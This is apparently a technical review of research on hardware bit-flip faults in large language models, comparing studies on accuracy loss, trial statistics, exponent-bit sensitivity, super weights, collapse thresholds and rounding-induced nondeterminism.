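| Main general-purpose models | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Falcon3-7B | Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek 7B, Gemma 7B |
| Test sets | 9 | 13 |
| Weight faults | two bits in one weight | one bit |
| Activation faults | one or two bits | one bit |
| Runs per prompt | 500 to 3,000 | 10 for each setting |
| Loss expressed as | percentage of the fault-free score | percentage points |
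| Largest reported loss | 13.09% | 5.01 points, averaged over three models |

The percentages are on different scales. Sun and colleagues divided each score by the fault-free score, while Huang and colleagues' figures match simple differences between three-model averages. The 4.25-point loss was on BoolQ, where the fault-free average was 83.71%, and the 5.01-point loss was on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, where the fault-free average was 42.43%. On Sun and colleagues' scale, these losses would be about 5.1% and 11.8%.

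Averaging also hides differences between models. Gemma's HumanEval score fell from 32.22% to 26.91% when a weight fault occurred at the first token. This relative loss of 16.5% exceeds Sun and colleagues' maximum, even though only one bit had flipped.

In Sun and colleagues' study, Qwen2.5-7B had the largest loss, on GSM8K maths problems with two bits flipped in a weight. Falcon3-7B lost 9.36% under the same conditions. Across models and fault types, the average loss was 1.65% on multiple-choice tasks and 3.2% on generative tasks. A multiple-choice answer stays correct if the right option still scores highest, whereas a mistake partway through a written solution can carry through to the end.

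Huang and colleagues also tested flipping a second bit in the same weight. Phi-3.5-mini's average accuracy over the 13 tasks was 63.97% with one flip and 61.92% with two. The fault-free average of their published scores is about 65.5%, so the second flip more than doubled the loss, from 1.6 to 3.6 points, although they describe the difference between one and two flips as slight. Some increase is expected, because two random flips are twice as likely as one to include the highest exponent bit.

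It is less clear how long a weight fault lasted in LLMFI. Huang and colleagues write that such faults affect the entire inference. If so, a fault that starts in prefill should do at least as much damage as one that starts at the first token. But in all four generative tasks, faults at the first token caused a slightly larger average loss. This may be noise, or the tool may have undone each flip at the end of the stage where it was injected.

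### The disagreement over mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small router sends each token through a few of several parallel feedforward networks, called experts. These models might tolerate corrupted weights better than dense models, which use all their weights for every token.

Huang and colleagues found that weight faults during prefill reduced the scores of Phi-3.5-MoE, a mixture-of-experts model, less than those of the dense Phi-3.5-mini. The mixture model lost 0.66 points on ARC, a set of school science questions, and 1.50 on BoolQ, while the dense model lost 1.38 and 2.33. Activation faults affected the two models about equally.

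Sun and colleagues found the opposite on multiple-choice questions, including ARC. Their mixture-of-experts model was slightly more vulnerable than a dense Llama model on these questions, but more resilient in translation and question answering. They suggest that a faulty expert affects part of the prompt during prefill, and that the error then spreads to other tokens and changes which experts later blocks use. A multiple-choice test ends at that point, but a longer answer continues, and many of its later tokens don't pass through the faulty expert.

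The conflict may come from how often the faulty expert was in use. Sun and colleagues' model sent each token through two of eight experts. If the router chose at random, a given expert would go unused for an entire 20-token prompt only 0.3% of the time (0.75^20), so the fault would nearly always enter the calculation. The difference in scale doesn't explain the conflict, because Phi-3.5-MoE still comes out ahead on ARC when the losses are divided by the fault-free scores.

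Huang and colleagues write that only 20 to 30% of experts were active on ARC and BoolQ. If this is the share used over a whole prompt, most faults would have landed in unused weights, which would explain their result. If it is the share used for each token, the explanation is much weaker, because their ARC prompts included ten worked examples, whose tokens together could have activated most of the experts.

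The pairs of models also differed. Sun and colleagues compared a community-made combination of eight 3-billion-parameter experts with a single 3-billion-parameter model. Phi-3.5-MoE has 41.9 billion parameters, about eleven times as many as Phi-3.5-mini. Without faults, it scored 90.43% on ARC, and Phi-3.5-mini scored 85.20%. Phi-3.5-MoE may have resisted faults better simply because it assigned higher probabilities to its answers.

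The differences could also be due to chance. Sun and colleagues call theirs slight, and Huang and colleagues report no confidence intervals. When the weight fault occurred at the first token, the mixture-of-experts model's advantage on BoolQ was only 0.10 points. Neither result settles whether mixture-of-experts models are safer in general. A fairer test would apply both fault models to the same pair of networks.

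The two groups agree that the router is sensitive. When Sun and colleagues injected faults only into the router, the faults changed the choice of experts in 78.6% of runs, and 47.4% of those runs produced at least one different token. But the router holds less than 0.1% of the parameters in Huang and colleagues' model, so a random fault would rarely hit it.

### How many trials are enough?

Researchers estimate failure rates from a sample because no experiment can test every bit of a large model. The precision of the estimate depends mainly on the number of trials, not the size of the model.

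In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) ran 500 trials on the small model OPT-125M, each flipping random weight bits at a rate of 3 in 10,000. They counted a trial as a catastrophic failure if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts a text, rose above 100, which happened in 26 trials (5.2%). Because each trial flipped many bits, 5.2% is not the failure rate for a single flip. At the same flip rate, a model about four times as large had roughly 859,000 flips per trial.

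To find the uncertainty in the 5.2%, let p be the observed rate, n the number of trials and z = 1.96, the usual value for 95% confidence. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, is

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.052 and n = 500, this gives 0.0554 ± 0.0197, or about 3.6% to 7.5%. If researchers repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. Liu and Chen also show a selection of 100 trials, 5 of which failed. Those trials alone would give an interval of 2.2% to 11.2%. Halving the width of an interval generally takes about four times as many trials.

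The failure rate may be above zero even when no trial fails. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, the upper limit at 95% confidence. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%.

Liu and Chen got this result when they tested their defence, which spreads the influence of unusually large activations across many values. They saw no failures in 1,000 trials on each of four protected models, but warn that this is not a guarantee. Three of the models had failed only once or twice without the defence, so their drop to zero is weak evidence that it helped. The perplexity scores are more informative. On Llama-2-7B, the worst score was 934 without the defence and 6.36 with it. The fourth model, Qwen2.5-7B, went from 34 failures to none, which is very unlikely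 to be chance.

Small counts also make ratios unreliable. For the Llama 3.2 models, Chai and colleagues report that flips in the highest exponent bit of a 32-bit value caused silent corruption in 24.2% of runs, 95.8 times the rate for low-order bits. This implies a low-order rate of about 0.25%, or around ten events in 4,000 runs (500 at each of four low-order positions in two models). Given the uncertainty in that count alone, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 50 to 200.

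If a study runs the same number of trials at every bit position, a plain average of the results estimates the effect of a random flip. In their first study, Yamamoto and Matsuura ran 30 trials for each combination of 16 bit positions and five batch sizes, which gave 150 trials per position and 2,400 in total. Chai and colleagues tested only 10 of 32 positions, including the top two, so a plain average of their results would give the highest bits too much weight.

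Random sampling can also miss rare but disastrous bits. If 1,000 of the 112 billion bits in a 7-billion-weight model would each destroy its output when flipped, 13 million random flips would have only about an 11% chance of hitting at least one. Finding such bits requires a targeted search. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, for example, covers the 64 top-ranked bits from each of five search methods. Such tests show how much damage a flip can do, but not how often a random fault would cause that damage.

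### Trials that share a bit or a prompt

The interval for Liu and Chen's 500 trials assumes that the trials are independent, which is reasonable because each used a new random set of flips. Many experiments instead test the same prompts and the same flips repeatedly. Results that share a prompt or a flip tend to be alike, because some prompts are sensitive to almost any fault and some flips disturb almost any prompt.

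Sun and colleagues ran 1,000 injections on each of 100 selected questions from each multiple-choice test set, or 100,000 trials per set. If m trials share each question and the correlation between them is r, n trials are equivalent to about n/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. Even a correlation of 0.05 would make the 100,000 trials equivalent to only about 2,000. Sun and colleagues give 95% error margins but don't mention adjusting them for shared questions, so the margins may be too narrow.

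When the same flips are tested on the same prompts, the results form a table with a row for each flip and a column for each prompt. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, describes a way to estimate uncertainty from such a table by resampling its rows and columns separately. Yamamoto and Matsuura used this method, also called a two-way cluster bootstrap. It works as follows:

1. Draw as many flips as the table contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
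2. Draw the prompts in the same way.
3. Count each result once for every combination of its flip and prompt. If a flip was drawn twice and a prompt three times, their shared result counts six times.
4. Calculate the failure rate, then repeat the procedure thousands of times. The middle 95% of the rates forms the interval.

According to *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018), no resampling method gives exactly the right variance for this kind of table. Owen's method usually makes the intervals slightly too wide, which is safer than making them too narrow.

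The adjustment can widen the interval considerably. In their first trivia test, Yamamoto and Matsuura tested each of 30 mantissa flips on 92 questions that the model had answered correctly. Of the 2,760 answers, 19 (0.69%) became wrong. Treating the answers as independent would give an interval of about 0.44% to 1.07%, while the two-way bootstrap gave 0 to 2.03%.

The lower end of the interval is zero because all 19 errors came from two questions. About 13% of random draws of 92 questions leave out both, and the error rate in those draws is zero.

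Yamamoto and Matsuura then tested the same 30 flips on 2,160 new questions. They found 204 errors across 33 questions, for an estimated error rate of 0.31% (interval 0.17% to 0.48%). Greedy decoding produces the same answer whenever the prompt and flip are the same, so more trials help only if they include new prompts or new flips.

### Why the healthy model has to be good at the task

A small drop in accuracy is weak evidence that a model withstands faults if the model was close to guessing without them. Huang and colleagues ran into this problem with XCOPA, a multilingual reasoning test. Each question has two options, so guessing gives about 50%, and their three models averaged only 55.72% without a fault. If a fault turned every answer into a guess, accuracy would fall by less than 6 points on XCOPA, compared with almost 34 points on BoolQ, where the fault-free average was 83.71%.

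Dividing by the fault-free score can create the opposite problem, making random variation look like serious damage when that score is low. Losing one correct answer lowers the score by 1.25% for a model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, but by 5% for a model that answers only 20 correctly.

Faults can also turn wrong answers into right ones. Sun and colleagues found that performance improved considerably under activation faults on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. An overall score shows only the net effect, so it can stay the same while many individual answers change.

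One solution is to test only questions that the model answers correctly without faults, as Yamamoto and Matsuura did, and as Chai and colleagues did in part of their study. Any change in correctness is then a loss. But this can exclude questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time, and Yamamoto and Matsuura found nearly all the harm on such questions. The resulting rate also applies only to questions the model gets right in the baseline run.

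Even with a strong baseline, very small differences may be noise. In Huang and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, faults in later decode steps came after the answer but still shifted some scores by up to 0.23 points, which the researchers attribute to the script that extracts the answers. The mixture-of-experts model's 0.10-point advantage on BoolQ is smaller than the largest of these shifts.

In their test of individual bit positions, Phi-3.5-mini scored as high as 92.89% on BoolQ with a fault at some positions, almost nine points above its fault-free score of 84.00%. A random flip is unlikely to improve a model that much. The test may have used fewer or easier questions, in which case the fault-free score should have been measured on the same questions.

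## Why does one corrupted weight sometimes destroy the output altogether?

On average, a random bit flip in one weight lowers a model's test scores by a few percent. Most flips have little or no visible effect, but a few leave the model unable to write a sentence. The effect depends mostly on how much the flip changes the weight and on the size of the activations the weight multiplies.

### One weight and its possible flips

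A weight of 0.02 is ordinary in a language model. FP16 stores it as roughly 1.28 × 2^−6, so the exponent field holds −6 + 15 = 9, or 01001 in binary. If the highest exponent bit flips, the field becomes 11001, or 25, and the weight becomes 1.28 × 2^10, or about 1,311. That is 2^16, or 65,536, times the original value. In BF16, the same flip changes the exponent field from 121 to 249 and multiplies the weight by 2^128.

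| Flipped bit | 0.02 in FP16 becomes | 0.02 in BF16 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Exponent, highest | 1,311 | 6.8 × 10^36 |
| Exponent, 2nd | 0.00008 | 1.1 × 10^−21 |
| Exponent, 3rd | 0.32 | 4.7 × 10^−12 |
| Exponent, 4th | 0.08 | 3.1 × 10^−7 |
| Exponent, 5th | 0.01 | 0.00008 |
| Exponent, 6th to 8th | (none) | 0.32, 0.08 or 0.01 |
| Mantissa, highest | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| Mantissa, lowest | 0.01999 | 0.0201 |

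Only flipping the highest exponent bit produces a huge number. That bit is 0 in every weight smaller than 2, as nearly all weights in a typical model are, so flipping it almost always makes the weight far too large. The other exponent flips in the table either multiply the weight by at most 16 or shrink it, in several cases almost to zero.

INT8 has no exponent. With a scale of 0.1/127, the software stores a weight of 0.02 as the whole number 25. The highest bit counts for −128, so flipping it turns 25 into −103 and the weight into about −0.08. A single flip can move an INT8 weight by at most 128 steps, which is about the size of the largest weight that shares its scale. A flip in the scale, however, changes every weight that shares it.

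### How a large number becomes a repeated symbol

Suppose the damaged weight belongs to a matrix that takes in 4,096 activations for each token and returns 4,096 new ones, and that the activations are all about 1 in size. Each new activation is a sum of 4,096 products:

y_j = x_1·W_1j + x_2·W_2j + … + x_4096·W_4096j

If the weights are about 0.02 in size and their signs are mixed, most of the products cancel, and the sum is typically about 0.02 × √4096 = 1.28. After the FP16 flip, one product is 1,311 instead of 0.02, so one of the 4,096 results is about a thousand times too large. The oversized result appears in the same position, or channel, for every token of every prompt.

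Each block of the model adds its results to a running total and passes the total to the next block. This arrangement, called a skip connection, carries the oversized value through the rest of the model.

Before each attention or feedforward layer, the model normalizes the running total. A common method divides every channel by the root mean square of all the channels. If 4,095 channels are about 1 and the last is 1,311, the root mean square is about 20.5. The division shrinks the undamaged channels to about 0.05 and leaves the damaged one at about 64. The information about the prompt is still there, but it is about 20 times weaker, and one channel that has nothing to do with the prompt dominates the result.

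Attention then compares tokens by multiplying their queries and keys, and turns the scores into proportions with the softmax function, which divides each token's e^score by the sum of e^score over all tokens. If every token has the same oversized channel, their keys are almost alike and the model can hardly distinguish them. If the channel is much larger for one token than for the others, that token can receive nearly all the attention, because a token whose score is 20 points higher than another's gets 485 million times as much attention.

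The output layer computes a score for each token in the vocabulary by multiplying the final list of activations by that token's row of weights. When one channel dominates the list, each token's score depends almost entirely on its weight for that channel. The same token then scores highest at every step and for every prompt, so the model repeats it.

In BF16, a corrupted value can instead cause an overflow during normalization. The value 6.8 × 10^36 fits in BF16, but its square is too large for the 32-bit floating point that software commonly uses for this step. The root mean square becomes infinite, and dividing by it turns every channel into zero. In a model without added constants (biases), the later layers then return zeros too, and all tokens get the same score. A program that breaks ties by position will then always pick the first token in the vocabulary.

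NaN appears when the value is already infinite before normalization, because infinity divided by infinity is undefined. In both 16-bit formats, the damaged weight in the example is about 2% of the largest number the format can hold, so multiplying it by an activation of 50 can overflow to infinity. Any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN, so NaN soon spreads to every token score. Depending on the software, the program then stops with an error or keeps returning the same token.

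*Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* gives some evidence that a collapsed model can produce much the same output whatever the prompt. The experimenters took 64 INT8 bits in Llama-2-7B that AttentionBreaker, a search method for damaging bits, had selected. They flipped the bits one at a time and recorded the first token of the model's answer to each of 1,140 multiple-choice questions. For 53 of the 64 bits, more than half of the questions got the same token, most often a newline or other white space. For 25 bits, at least 90% did. Collapse doesn't always take this form, because in Mistral-7B, at least 31 of the 64 bits selected by another search method cut accuracy by at least half without making any one token dominate.

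### Why most flips die out

The same arithmetic explains why the other flips usually have little effect. In the example, flipping the highest mantissa bit adds 0.0078 to a sum of about 1.28, an error of 0.6%. For comparison, rounding a number to BF16 can cause an error of up to 0.4%. Shrinking the weight to zero changes the sum by 1.6%, and reversing its sign changes it by 3%. Only one of 4,096 channels has this error, and the later layers combine it with thousands of correct values. The error matters only if two tokens were almost tied for the highest score.

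Even a large change in a weight has little effect if the weight multiplies an activation close to zero. Activations vary widely in size, so identical bit flips in two neighbouring weights can have very different effects.

### Bit position and number format

In experiments, as the arithmetic predicts, flipping the highest exponent bit does the most damage. On BoolQ, flipping that bit in an FP16 activation cut Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy from 84.00% to 62.79%, while flipping any other bit left it at 80.46% or higher. Huang and colleagues report the same pattern for their two other models and for the ARC science questions. Accuracy would have fallen by the same amount if about 62% of the BoolQ answers had become random yes-or-no guesses, so this flip was often destructive but probably not always.

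These faults were in activations, so they don't directly show how often a corrupted weight has the same effect, but results for random bit flips in weights allow a rough estimate. Single flips in Phi-3.5-mini's weights during prefill lowered its GSM8K maths score from 83.03% to 80.72%. If the entire 2.31-point loss came from the one in sixteen flips that hit the highest exponent bit, those flips lowered the score by an average of 37 points, or about 45% of its original value.

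The two-bit weight faults in Sun and colleagues' experiments suggest that flipping the highest exponent bit ruins the answer in a higher share of cases. Two random flips in a 16-bit weight include that bit 12.5% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B lost 13.09% of its GSM8K score under these faults and Falcon3-7B lost 9.36%, about what one would expect if flipping the bit ruined the answer in at least three-quarters of cases. The rate of distorted text under memory faults, 13.28%, is also close to 12.5%. The higher share would make sense if these models ran in BF16, where flipping the bit changes the weight far more.

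Together, the estimates imply that up to one in every 16 to 36 random bit flips destroys the answer of a model with 16-bit weights. The true rate is probably somewhat lower, because other bits also do some harm and some of the lost answers were readable but wrong.

Huang and colleagues also ranked number formats by how well the models recovered from faults. Quantized integers did best, followed by FP16, 32-bit floating point and BF16. The researchers attribute BF16's last place to its large exponent field. The 32-bit format has an equally large exponent field, but a random flip hits its highest exponent bit only one time in 32, compared with one in 16 for BF16, which may be why it ranks higher.

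They then converted only Phi-3.5-mini's down-projections to INT8. A down-projection is the matrix at the end of a feedforward layer that shortens each token's list of numbers back to its normal length. With random activation faults at the first token, the drop in accuracy shrank from 4.65 points to 1.19 on BoolQ and from 3.44 to 1.38 on ARC. This improvement is surprisingly large, because the faults could occur in several kinds of layer and only one kind had changed. The conversion also lowered accuracy by about one point when there was no fault, which is most of the time.

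In *Bit-Flip Error Resilience in LLMs*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2025) protected exponent bits and used a special form of fine-tuning. Together, the two measures improved GPT-2's perplexity under faults by 36.35 points. This fits the evidence on exponents, but the figure doesn't separate the effect of protecting them from that of fine-tuning.

The highest bits also matter most in INT8. Flipping bit j, counting from zero, changes the stored number by 2^j, twice as much as flipping the bit below it. If all eight bits are equally likely to flip, the highest accounts for 75% of the mean squared error and the lowest four together for only 0.4%.

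*SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for hiding error-correcting bits inside a model's weights. The code repairs the four highest bits of each protected weight and leaves errors in the lower four. With 6% of the bits in the protected layers flipped, all the tested models collapsed without the code. With it, the perplexity of Qwen2.5-7B stayed at 7.72 and that of the much smaller Qwen2-0.5B rose from 17.34 to 17.44. Only the two smallest models, DistilGPT-2 and GPT-2, got noticeably worse.

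### Where in the model the fault occurs

A fault near the end of the model has fewer layers after it to dilute the error. Huang and colleagues injected activation faults into each of Phi-3.5-mini's 32 blocks while it generated the first token. Accuracy on ARC was between 81.26% and 82.21% when the fault was in one of the first 29 blocks, and between 80.16% and 80.39% when it was in one of the last three. The last three or four blocks were also the most sensitive in the other models they tested. Accuracy without faults was 85.20%, so a fault in any block lowered it by about three points or more, and the block's position made only a small further difference.

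Depth doesn't reliably predict the damage from every kind of fault, though. In the same study, corrupting the key-value cache instead gave an accuracy of 82.50% for layer 8 and 73.33% for layer 9.

The down-projection was the part of a block most vulnerable to faults. Activation faults in the last block's down-projection reduced BoolQ accuracy by 7.2 points for Phi-3.5-mini, 10.0 for DeepSeek 7B and 10.4 for Gemma 7B. The matrix that lengthens each token's list of numbers at the start of the feedforward layer was the most resilient part. Huang and colleagues attribute this difference to the change in length, which spreads an error over more numbers when the list grows and concentrates it when the list shrinks.

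Another explanation is that the down-projection's results are added directly to the running total, while an error earlier in the feedforward layer must first pass through thousands of small weights. The results of the attention layer's last matrix are also added directly to the total. When the researchers checked for errors only in layers that shorten the list or keep its length, such as these two, they recovered 80 to 90% of the lost accuracy. We would expect this result under either explanation, so it doesn't show which one is right.

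### Why INT8 models still collapse

INT8 limits how far one flip can move a weight, but not the size of the activation that the weight multiplies. Liu and Chen ran 500 trials of random bit flips on OPT-125M. Perplexity stayed near its normal level in most trials, but it rose above 100 in 26 of them and reached 6,442 in the worst. Each trial flipped about 200,000 of the roughly 680 million bits in the tested weights.

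To identify which flips were responsible, Liu and Chen narrowed down the set of flips in some of the failed trials and replayed individual ones. Some single flips were enough to ruin the model. Liu and Chen call these bits single points of failure.

The flips Liu and Chen traced all affected weights that multiply the same activation channel, number 706. Its values reached about 6, compared with at most about 0.2 for the channels around it. If a flip in the highest bit of an INT8 weight moves the weight by 0.1, it changes the result by 0.02 when the activation is 0.2 and by 0.6, or 30 times as much, when the activation is 6. Liu and Chen traced only a selection of the failures, so others may have different causes. But their defence, which spreads out large activations, was successful, and this supports their explanation.

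Differences in these outlier activations may also explain why single-bit flips do much less damage to some models than to others. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, flipping a single bit raised perplexity to 1,000 or more for 69 of the 320 selected bits in Llama-2-7B, 58 in Mistral-7B and only 3 in Gemma-2-2B. The paper suggests that outlier activations are part of the reason, but doesn't test this. The search methods may also be worse at finding Gemma's vulnerable bits.

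Accuracy loss can understate the damage. Of AttentionBreaker's 64 bits, 62 reduced Mistral-7B's accuracy by at least half, but only one did so in Llama-2-7B, even though 61 of them raised Llama's perplexity to 1,000 or more. Llama answered 47.1% of the four-option questions correctly without a fault, so falling to the 25% expected from guessing would be a relative loss of only 47%. A completely broken Llama could therefore still lose less than half its accuracy.

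### Super weights

A model can also collapse because a fault removes a large value it depends on. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set a single weight in Llama-7B to zero. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211, and average accuracy over seven tests fell from 70.11% to 35.14%. On a test where the model must supply the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 73.51% to 0.52%. When they instead kept that weight and set 7,000 of the largest other weights to zero, perplexity rose only to 6.08.

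A single weight that can destroy the output when corrupted is called a super weight. It sits in a down-projection, where it multiplies an input that is already large and produces an enormous activation. Skip connections carry this activation through the rest of the model at the same size and position, regardless of the prompt. Removing the weight reduced the activation by 75%.

The model has learned to rely on the enormous activation that the super weight produces. Without this weight, Llama-7B assigned about twice the usual probability to "the", five times the usual probability to a full stop and ten times to a comma. Given the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the healthy model predicted "cold" with 81.4% probability, while the damaged model's top prediction was "the", at 9.0%. When Yu and colleagues restored the activation but not the weight, the model regained only about two-fifths of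 the lost accuracy, so the weight must also affect the output in other ways.

These experiments set weights to zero rather than flipping bits, but some bit flips have nearly the same effect. In BF16, flipping any one of four exponent bits divides a weight between about 0.008 and 2 by 256 or more. Smaller changes are much less dangerous. Multiplying super weights by moderate factors, up to 3, sometimes improved accuracy slightly, so a mantissa flip in a super weight should usually be harmless.

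Yu and colleagues found between one and six super weights per model. They write that these are always in an early layer, although their list includes one in layer 24 of OLMo-7B. Early positions seem to conflict with the finding that the last blocks are the most sensitive, but that finding came from one-time activation errors, which later layers could dilute. A missing super weight removes something that all the later layers depend on.

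Later tests confirm that super weights exist but not that every model has them. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed weights at previously published positions in five models, and all five collapsed. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024. In five other models, they chose the weights by size and saw no measurable effect. They conclude that not all models have super weights. But Yu and colleagues had already shown that size is a poor way to find super weights, so the second five may have some that weren't found.

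Subramanian and colleagues also checked whether the critical positions depend on the prompt. In OLMo-1B, nine weights produced the largest activation spikes in all 1,000 text samples. A weight that always causes a spike isn't necessarily critical, though, and the earlier list for this model has only two super weights.

Mixture-of-experts models may be less vulnerable to this failure. In *Language models are getting harder to kill*, a blog post from the company Ceramic AI, Wesel (2025) looked for super weights in several of them. All had suspicious activation spikes, but only Qwen3-MoE could no longer write coherent text when he zeroed the weights causing the spikes. One of its answers became a long string of 2s. The three weights he zeroed in Qwen3-MoE belong to the three experts, out of 6,144, that *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* had identified as critical.

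The strings of repeated symbols in Wesel's examples are partly due to his sampling temperature of 2.0, which makes unlikely tokens much more common than in normal use. At ordinary settings, the damaged model often ended its message immediately, so a user would have seen a blank answer.

Super weights are mainly a concern when somebody chooses which bit to flip, because random faults in 16-bit models rarely hit them. Six super weights with five dangerous bits each make 30 bits, so a random flip in a model with 112 billion bits would hit one of those 30 about once in 4 billion tries. Random faults are far more likely to cause collapse by flipping the highest exponent bits of ordinary weights.

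### The number of flips and the size of the model

More bit flips do more damage on average, but the number of flips poorly predicts the damage in a particular case. Rahaman and colleagues ran two versions of AttentionBreaker on the same INT8 model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had a perplexity of 10.89 without faults. One version raised perplexity to 64,978 by flipping 10 bits, while the other flipped just over a million bits and raised it only to 504.

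Yan and colleagues conclude that smaller models are more vulnerable. After 5,000 bit flips, their 1.5-billion-parameter model had an accuracy of 0.048, while their 70-billion-parameter model had 0.584. But this comparison favours the larger model, because the share of its bits that were flipped was about 47 times lower if both models used the same number format. If a memory chip corrupts a fixed share of its bits, a larger model will have more flips.

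The 70-billion-parameter result also can't apply to all number formats. About 300 of 5,000 random flips in FP16 weights would hit a highest exponent bit, which by the estimates above would almost certainly destroy the model's output. The models in this experiment came from quantized files, where most bits belong to small whole numbers.

Rahaman and colleagues avoided the problem of unequal shares by flipping the same percentage of bits in each of several INT8 models, which ranged from 82 million to 13 billion parameters. All the unprotected models collapsed at every rate tested, from 1% upwards. Perplexity reached the test's ceiling of one million in models below 3 billion parameters and was between 100 and 100,000 in larger ones, although the researchers elsewhere report one million for a 7-billion-parameter model.

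The experimenters gave each output channel in the larger models its own scale but used a single scale for each weight matrix in the smaller ones, so size alone may not explain the larger models' apparent advantage. A separate scale can be smaller, which reduces the damage from every flip. The flip rates were also extreme, since 1% of the bits in the 13-billion-parameter model is about a billion flips.

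Model size didn't determine robustness in the other INT8 experiments. Gemma-2-2B, the smallest of the three models in the single-flip study, was the most robust. In Liu and Chen's tests without protection, Qwen2.5-7B failed far more often than the similarly sized Llama-2-7B. The distribution of a model's activations may matter more than its number of parameters.

### Is there a collapse threshold?

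Yan and colleagues describe a "collapse threshold", a number of flips beyond which performance drops sharply. The accuracy of their 7-billion-parameter model fell from 0.407 after 500 flips to 0.153 after 5,000. A real threshold would mean that damage builds up until the model can't compensate. But a sharp drop can also occur without build-up, if each flip has the same small chance of destroying the model.

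Suppose that chance is c. After n flips, the model has collapsed with probability

1 − (1 − c)^n

This probability rises from 10% to 90% when the number of flips, n, increases about 22-fold. Experimenters often increase n tenfold at a time, so most of the rise can fall between two neighbouring measurements and look sudden.

The drop in accuracy that Yan and colleagues report is no steeper than it would be if each flip had the same independent chance of causing a collapse. Suppose the model's accuracy is 0.6 without faults and zero after a collapse. An average of 0.407 after 500 flips would then mean that 68% of the trials had survived. After 5,000 flips, 0.68^10, or about 2%, would survive, and average accuracy would be about 0.01. The measured average is higher, at 0.153, so a threshold isn't needed to explain the drop.

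In 16-bit weights, an estimated one in 16 to 36 random flips is destructive, so half of all trials should collapse after about 11 to 25 flips. This fits Wen and colleagues' results on programming tasks, where every corrupted answer was nonsense when the flip rate exceeded the equivalent of about 112 flips in a model with 7 billion weights.

For INT8, Liu and Chen's results allow a rough estimate of how many bits can each destroy the model alone. If there are K such bits and each flips with probability p, a trial fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p = 0.0003 and a failure rate of 5.2%, K is about 180, or one bit in 4 million. Given sampling error alone, the true number could be between about 120 and 260, and it would be lower if some failures needed several flips together.

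At high flip rates, however, small errors do build up. If every bit of an INT8 weight flips with probability p, the typical (root mean square) error in the weight is

√(p × (4^0 + 4^1 + … + 4^7)) ≈ 148 × √p steps

At Liu and Chen's rate, this is about 2.6 steps. At 1%, the lowest rate in Rahaman and colleagues' language-model tests, it is about 15 steps, compared with 25 for the example weight of 0.02. Errors of this size throughout the model would probably ruin it even if it had no single points of failure.

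INT8 models may have something like a threshold at high flip rates, while at low rates collapse depends on whether one of the rare dangerous bits flips. The two can be distinguished by the spread of results between trials, but not by an average score. If accumulated errors cause the collapse, all trials at the same flip rate should get worse together. If rare bits cause the collapse, most trials should stay close to normal and a few should fail completely, which is the pattern Liu and Chen found.

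## When does a fault leave fluent text with wrong answers?

Most bit flips shift a model's token scores too little to make it collapse, and the text stays readable. The answer can still become wrong if the shift changes a token that the rest of the answer depends on. Whether the answer stays correct depends mainly on how far the top token's score was ahead of the next one and how reliably the model gets that question right.

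### Near-ties between tokens

With greedy decoding, a fault changes the text only where a different token ends up with the highest score. Suppose the two leading tokens have scores z_1 and z_2, and the fault changes these scores by d_1 and d_2. The second token overtakes the first if

d_2 − d_1 > z_1 − z_2

The softmax function turns the gap between two scores into a ratio of probabilities, e^(z_1 − z_2). If the top token has a probability of 95% and the next one 1%, the gap is about 4.6. If their probabilities are 30% and 29%, the gap is 0.034, so a disturbance more than a hundred times smaller than in the first case can reverse their order.

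*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which a model chose differently between two almost equally likely words in different runs, without any injected fault. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, and wrote "know". In another run of the same question, both words had a probability of about 46.65%, and the model wrote "have". The probabilities in the first run imply that the two words' scores (logits) differed by 0.125, because e^0.125 is 1.133, the ratio of 49.75 to 43.91. BF16 stores numbers between 16 and 32 in steps of 0.125, so if the scores were in that range, the two runs may have differed by a single rounding step.

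The model then continues from the new token. Writing "have" instead of "know" may change only the phrasing. In an example from *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), a small numerical difference changes the next word from "eggs" to "butter", which is more likely to change the meaning. Even after a change like that, the model may reach the same conclusion.

### Rounding errors have the same effect

Healthy hardware disturbs token scores all the time, because computers round most of their results, and the rounding depends on the order of the calculation. Yuan and colleagues give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16. Adding the two small numbers first gives 1.0078, but adding 0.0016 and 1 first gives exactly 1, because neither small number alone is large enough to move the sum to the next value BF16 can store.

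The order of such sums can depend on the batch size, the number of requests the software processes together, which varies with the load on the service. Researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted on Willison's blog (2025), consider this the main reason live services give different answers to the same prompt.

Yuan and colleagues ran four models under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, using greedy decoding. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes long chains of reasoning, was the least stable. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems, its accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points, or nearly three problems. In 32-bit precision the standard deviation was zero. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy in BF16 varied by only 1.04 points, since gains and losses largely cancel out in a bigger test.

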